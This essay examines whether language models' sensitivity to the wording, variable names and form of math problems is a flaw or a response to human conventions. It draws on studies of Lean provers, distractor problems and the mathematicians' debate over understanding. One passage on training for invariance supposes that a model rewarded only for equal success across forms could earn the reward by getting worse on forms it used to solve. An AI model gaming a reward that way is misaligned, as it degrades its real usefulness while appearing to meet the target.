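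They concede that robustness is still necessary, but this is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples. They interpret the effects of premise order as sensitivity to communication, yet the models in those studies answered fewer problems correctly when the order changed. If robustness is necessary, those errors are faults whatever their cause.

### The case for invariance

The opposing argument is that the sensitivity is a flaw, because equivalent problems have the same answer. This is especially clear in Lean, where known steps convert a proof of one form into a proof of the other. A prover that can prove only one form is failing to prove a theorem it could prove. Olejniczak and colleagues describe invariance as a key missing "inductive bias", a built-in assumption that guides what a model learns. They add that if a prover were invariant, any improvement on one statement would carry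 over to every equivalent one.

These results also show how the sensitivity can mislead users. Someone who wants a proof normally writes the statement once, in whatever form comes to mind. If the prover fails on that form 64 times out of 64, the user may conclude that the theorem is too hard or false, because nothing in the output shows that a small rewrite would have worked every time.

Hao and colleagues also argue that a high benchmark score may partly reflect reliance on surface cues. They hold that a robust solver should keep track of what each variable stands for even if its name is unfamiliar or misleading. GSM-Symbolic, a paper by Apple researchers, similarly states that a true reasoner would solve either all the renamed versions of a question or none.

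People can accept this standard without thinking that surface form is the biggest problem. Hao and colleagues call the remaining error from renaming "already-small" and would rather see work on transferring a proof plan to a new setting.

The argument that sensitivity is a flaw is strongest for small rewrites and weakens as the forms become more different. Olejniczak and colleagues define an ideal prover as one that succeeds equally often on any two statements that valid arguments can reduce to each other. Taken literally, this prover would be as likely to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as 1 + 1 = 2, because any two true theorems trivially imply each other. The researchers clearly intend something narrower, and their tests use modest rewrites. But mathematicians often spend months looking for an equivalent form that makes a problem tractable, so equal success on all equivalent forms isn't a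 reasonable demand in general.

Some tasks are also about the form itself. The answer to "Factor 3x + 9" is 3(x + 3), and if the problem gave that equivalent expression instead, there would be nothing left to do. A model that discarded surface form as soon as it read a problem could not do this exercise.

### Four test cases

Three questions help separate a flaw from an appropriate response. Does the cue carry information about what the author intended? Does it change the answer or only the way the model answers? Would a competent reader respond in the same way? The table applies these questions to four cases. The last column is a judgment, because none of the studies tested human readers on these cases.

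| Case | Information about intention | What changes | A competent reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| f and g for functions | Usually reliable | Mostly the manner | Would respond alike |
| A volume named "surfacearea" | None, since the name contradicts the definition | Sometimes the answer | Would follow the definition and perhaps query the name |
| Five smaller kiwis | Seems to carry some, but a researcher added it as a distractor | The answer | Might hesitate, but should answer 190 |
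| A rewritten Lean statement | Little, though it may suggest a method | Whether the prover finds a proof | Might choose another method, but would seldom fail completely |

Suppose a problem says that a and b are differentiable functions of x and asks for the derivative of ab. The answer is a′b + ab′, by the same rule that applies to functions named f and g. A helpful model might remind the reader that a and b are not constants here, which changes only the explanation. A model that treated them as constants and answered 0 would be brittle.

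If the problem never says what the letters mean and only asks for the derivative with respect to x, most readers would apply the product rule to fg and treat ab as a constant. A competent reader infers from the letters whether they stand for functions or constants, so renaming them changes the problem in practice. This example best supports the communicative reading. It also shows a risk of renaming variables automatically, since a program that only checks for clashes between names won't detect the change in meaning.

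PutnamGAP's misleading names include "surfacearea" for a volume. A self-contained example would be "Let surfacearea be the volume of a ball of radius 6. Find surfacearea." The definition is explicit, so the answer is the volume, (4/3)π × 6³ = 288π, rather than the surface area, 4π × 6² = 144π. A reader might reasonably wonder whether the problem contains a mistake, and a good answer could mention that possibility.

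The communicative reading is also a poor explanation for the losses that Hao and colleagues found, because misleading names hurt performance about as much as garbled ones. The losses seem to come more from the absence of familiar notation than from the false meaning of the new names.

A convention does plausibly explain the error caused by the remark about the smaller kiwis, because people seldom mention a detail for no reason. *DIMSUM* (2025) offers some evidence that the error comes from the role the model gives the remark. Its method adds an outline of how the parts of a text relate to each other. For the kiwi problem, the outline lists the three days of picking as successive events and marks the size of the five kiwis as background. With this outline, every Llama model tested answered correctly, including the old Llama 2 13B, whereas the stronger o1-mini had failed without it.

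This result comes from a single problem and a comparison between different models. Besides labeling the remark, the outline drops the word "but" and restates the question as one about the total number of kiwis. Any of these changes could have helped. None of them makes the arithmetic easier, though, so the result fits the view that models can do the sum but misjudge what belongs in it.

That explains why models answer 185, but the answer is still wrong. The error would be easier to defend if the question were vague, for example if it asked how many kiwis Oliver could sell.

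In a textbook, changing x² + 4x + 4 < 20 to (x + 2)² < 20 could hint that the reader should take square roots, which gives roughly x + 2 < 4.5 and leaves 1 and 2 as the only positive whole-number solutions. An author who wrote the expanded form might want the student to spot the square. But GPT-5.4 rewrote the Lean statements in miniF2F-rw to test provers, so there is no such intention behind their form, and Lean accepts any valid proof regardless of its style.

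A prover can reasonably use a different method on each form of a problem, or need an extra step for one of them. Complete failure on one form and complete success on another is harder to excuse. People find some forms easier than others, but a mathematician who can solve the factored version of a short competition problem will normally recognise the expanded one.

### One answer, several explanations

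A model can give the same answer to equivalent problems and still adapt its explanation to how each one is written. For example, the equations 3x + 9 = 0 and 3(x + 3) = 0 both give x = −3. It is natural to solve the first by subtracting 9 and dividing by 3, but quicker to solve the second by noticing that x + 3 must be zero. A tutor who starts from the form on the pupil's page is easier to follow.

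Whether training would preserve this flexibility depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model always solves both equations, but uses the "x + 3 must be zero" explanation 90 percent of the time for the factored equation and 10 percent of the time for the expanded one. Its success rate is 100 percent on both, so a penalty on differences in success would be

|1 − 1| = 0

and would leave the explanations alone. A penalty on differences in the text of the output would be

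|0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8

on a scale from 0 to 1, and would push the model towards giving every reader the same explanation.

The stricter definitions of invariance differ in how much they allow a model's output to change when variables are renamed. Işık and Li require the whole output to stay the same apart from the names. Under that definition, remarking that "surfacearea" is a confusing name for a volume counts against a model.

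Olejniczak and colleagues propose a requirement for provers that they call proof equivariance, which is less restrictive. Suppose a step t turns statement T into statement T′. Then, for any way q of finishing the proof,

P(q | T, after starting with t) = P(q | T′).

Once the prover has converted T into T′ with the step t, it should continue exactly as if the user had written T′. It may still start T in some other way. Provers that choose one tactic at a time can meet this requirement automatically, because after t they receive the same Lean state that T′ would have given them. Provers that write a whole proof in one go do not meet it automatically, and Olejniczak and colleagues think that changing this would require a severe redesign.

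Equal success on both forms of a problem is not enough. A prover that solves each form 20 percent of the time is invariant, and so is one that always fails. If a developer rewarded invariance but not accuracy, a model could earn the reward by getting worse on the forms it used to handle well.

Training for invariance might make explanations less responsive to human conventions, even without a penalty on their wording. For example, a model trained on thousands of theorems in which p is as likely to be a whole number as a prime may become less inclined to call a prime p when it writes for a person. Boguraev and colleagues worry about this kind of trade-off and think efforts to make proofs more correct should not damage the match with human conventions if people will read the results.

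They did not test whether such damage occurs. Neither did the researchers who trained models to resist rewrites. Tian and colleagues scored EvolProver by how many theorems it proved, and Gao and colleagues scored AbstRaL by how many answers it got right. Hao and colleagues leave training on renamed problems to future work. The trade-off is a reasonable concern, but none of these studies measured it.

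Researchers could test without much difficulty whether training a model on equivalent rewrites makes its explanations worse. They could ask the model, before and after the training, to explain problems that people had posed in their own notation. Those people would then rate the explanations without knowing which version wrote them. If accuracy evened out across forms but the ratings fell, the training would have made the model more consistent but worse at explaining.

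In the meantime, one way to reduce sensitivity is a rewriting ensemble, which divides a prover's attempts among several forms of a statement. It does not alter the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has learned about conventions. But the successful proof may be for a form the user never wrote, with the conversion steps added at the front, and someone who wants to read it might have to ask for a tidier version.

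Some older theorem provers have this invariance built in, because they represent a statement as a graph in which variable names and the order of swapped terms don't matter. According to Olejniczak and colleagues, these systems have struggled to match provers based on language models on harder problems. That may have more to do with how well each approach scales than with invariance, but it shows that ignoring surface form does not guarantee that a system is good at mathematics.

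### Missing ability or failed performance?

When a model solves one form of a problem and fails another, it may not understand the mathematics, or it may understand it and have slipped. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains psychologists' long-standing distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, a fluent English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance but still knows the past tense of "swim".

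The distinction has changed how researchers see infants. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. When they drop their toys without seeming to expect this, the reason is apparently poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

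Most of Firestone's machine examples come from image recognition. Many networks classified a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers trained networks on images in which texture no longer indicated the category, the networks classified by shape, as people do. The networks could have learned this strategy earlier, but their training hadn't required it.

The distractor results have a similar pattern. Most school problems contain only useful details, so a model trained on them gets little practice at ignoring irrelevant ones. When the GSM-DC researchers trained a small model on problems with many distractors, it got far better at ignoring them. This suggests that such models can separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

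Whether sensitivity to the rewriting of Lean statements is a flaw depends on which ability is being measured. If it is the ability to prove the underlying fact, a prover that succeeds on one form has it. But algebra also includes recognising that x² + 4x + 4 is a square, and a student who couldn't do that would be missing something. One test would be to have the prover try to show that the two forms are equivalent. If it can do that and can prove the easier form, it has every piece of a proof of the harder one and has failed only to combine them. Olejniczak and colleagues already used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to find some of their equivalence certificates, so they are well placed to check how often this happens.

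Firestone also recommends putting people under the same constraints as machines. In one experiment, people saw patterns of visual noise that networks had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to pick from the labels available to the network, they chose the same label more often than chance would predict, even though the labels seemed absurd.

Something similar could be true of the kiwi problem. The benchmark scores only the final number, so a solver gets no credit for asking whether the small kiwis count. A fair comparison would give people the same questions in a setting where every detail normally matters, and accept only a number. Some people might well leave out the small kiwis and answer 185.

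*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. It covers how to assess their capacities fairly and leaves aside whether developers should build models with humanlike ones. The two questions are easy to confuse here. Finding that people make the same mistake, or that a model has the knowledge to avoid it, helps explain the mistake but doesn't help a user who needed a proof and didn't get one.

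### Understanding as the goal of mathematics

How much the form of an answer matters depends on the purpose of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Terence Tao on September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major open problems. But they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

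The medallists said that after a famous problem was solved, mathematicians used to discuss the solution in talks, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until it could appear in a textbook. They fear that companies now announce results too quickly for this to happen, but they also think AI could help people understand mathematics. They did not discuss notation, wording or the sensitivity of models, so their declaration does not endorse the Communicative Math Hypothesis.

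It does support the value judgment behind the hypothesis. If the goal is understanding, a proof also has to make sense to a reader, and conventions about names, order and emphasis help with that. The way proofs read would not matter if the only goal were to know which statements are true, and the best system would then be one that gives correct answers whatever the surface form. Boguraev and colleagues made much the same point about understanding in 2024, when they warned that people gain little from theorems whose methods no one can communicate to them.

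Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just hand mathematicians a question and take away the answer without the explanation. Errors caused by a problem's notation or wording could do harm in this situation, because someone who doesn't understand the problem well is also unlikely to notice that a different wording would have produced a different answer.

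Not everyone accepts the medallists' position. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they do not fully understand, and Nguyen sees machine-generated proofs as an extension of that practice. In the other response, Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, also agrees about understanding but objects that universities have rewarded people for output for decades and can hardly blame machines for producing it efficiently.

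Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI system produces, as they do with difficult human proofs. In that case, finding a proof and explaining it are separate jobs. A system that searches for proofs can treat all small rewrites alike, but sensitivity to convention matters in the system that explains them to people.
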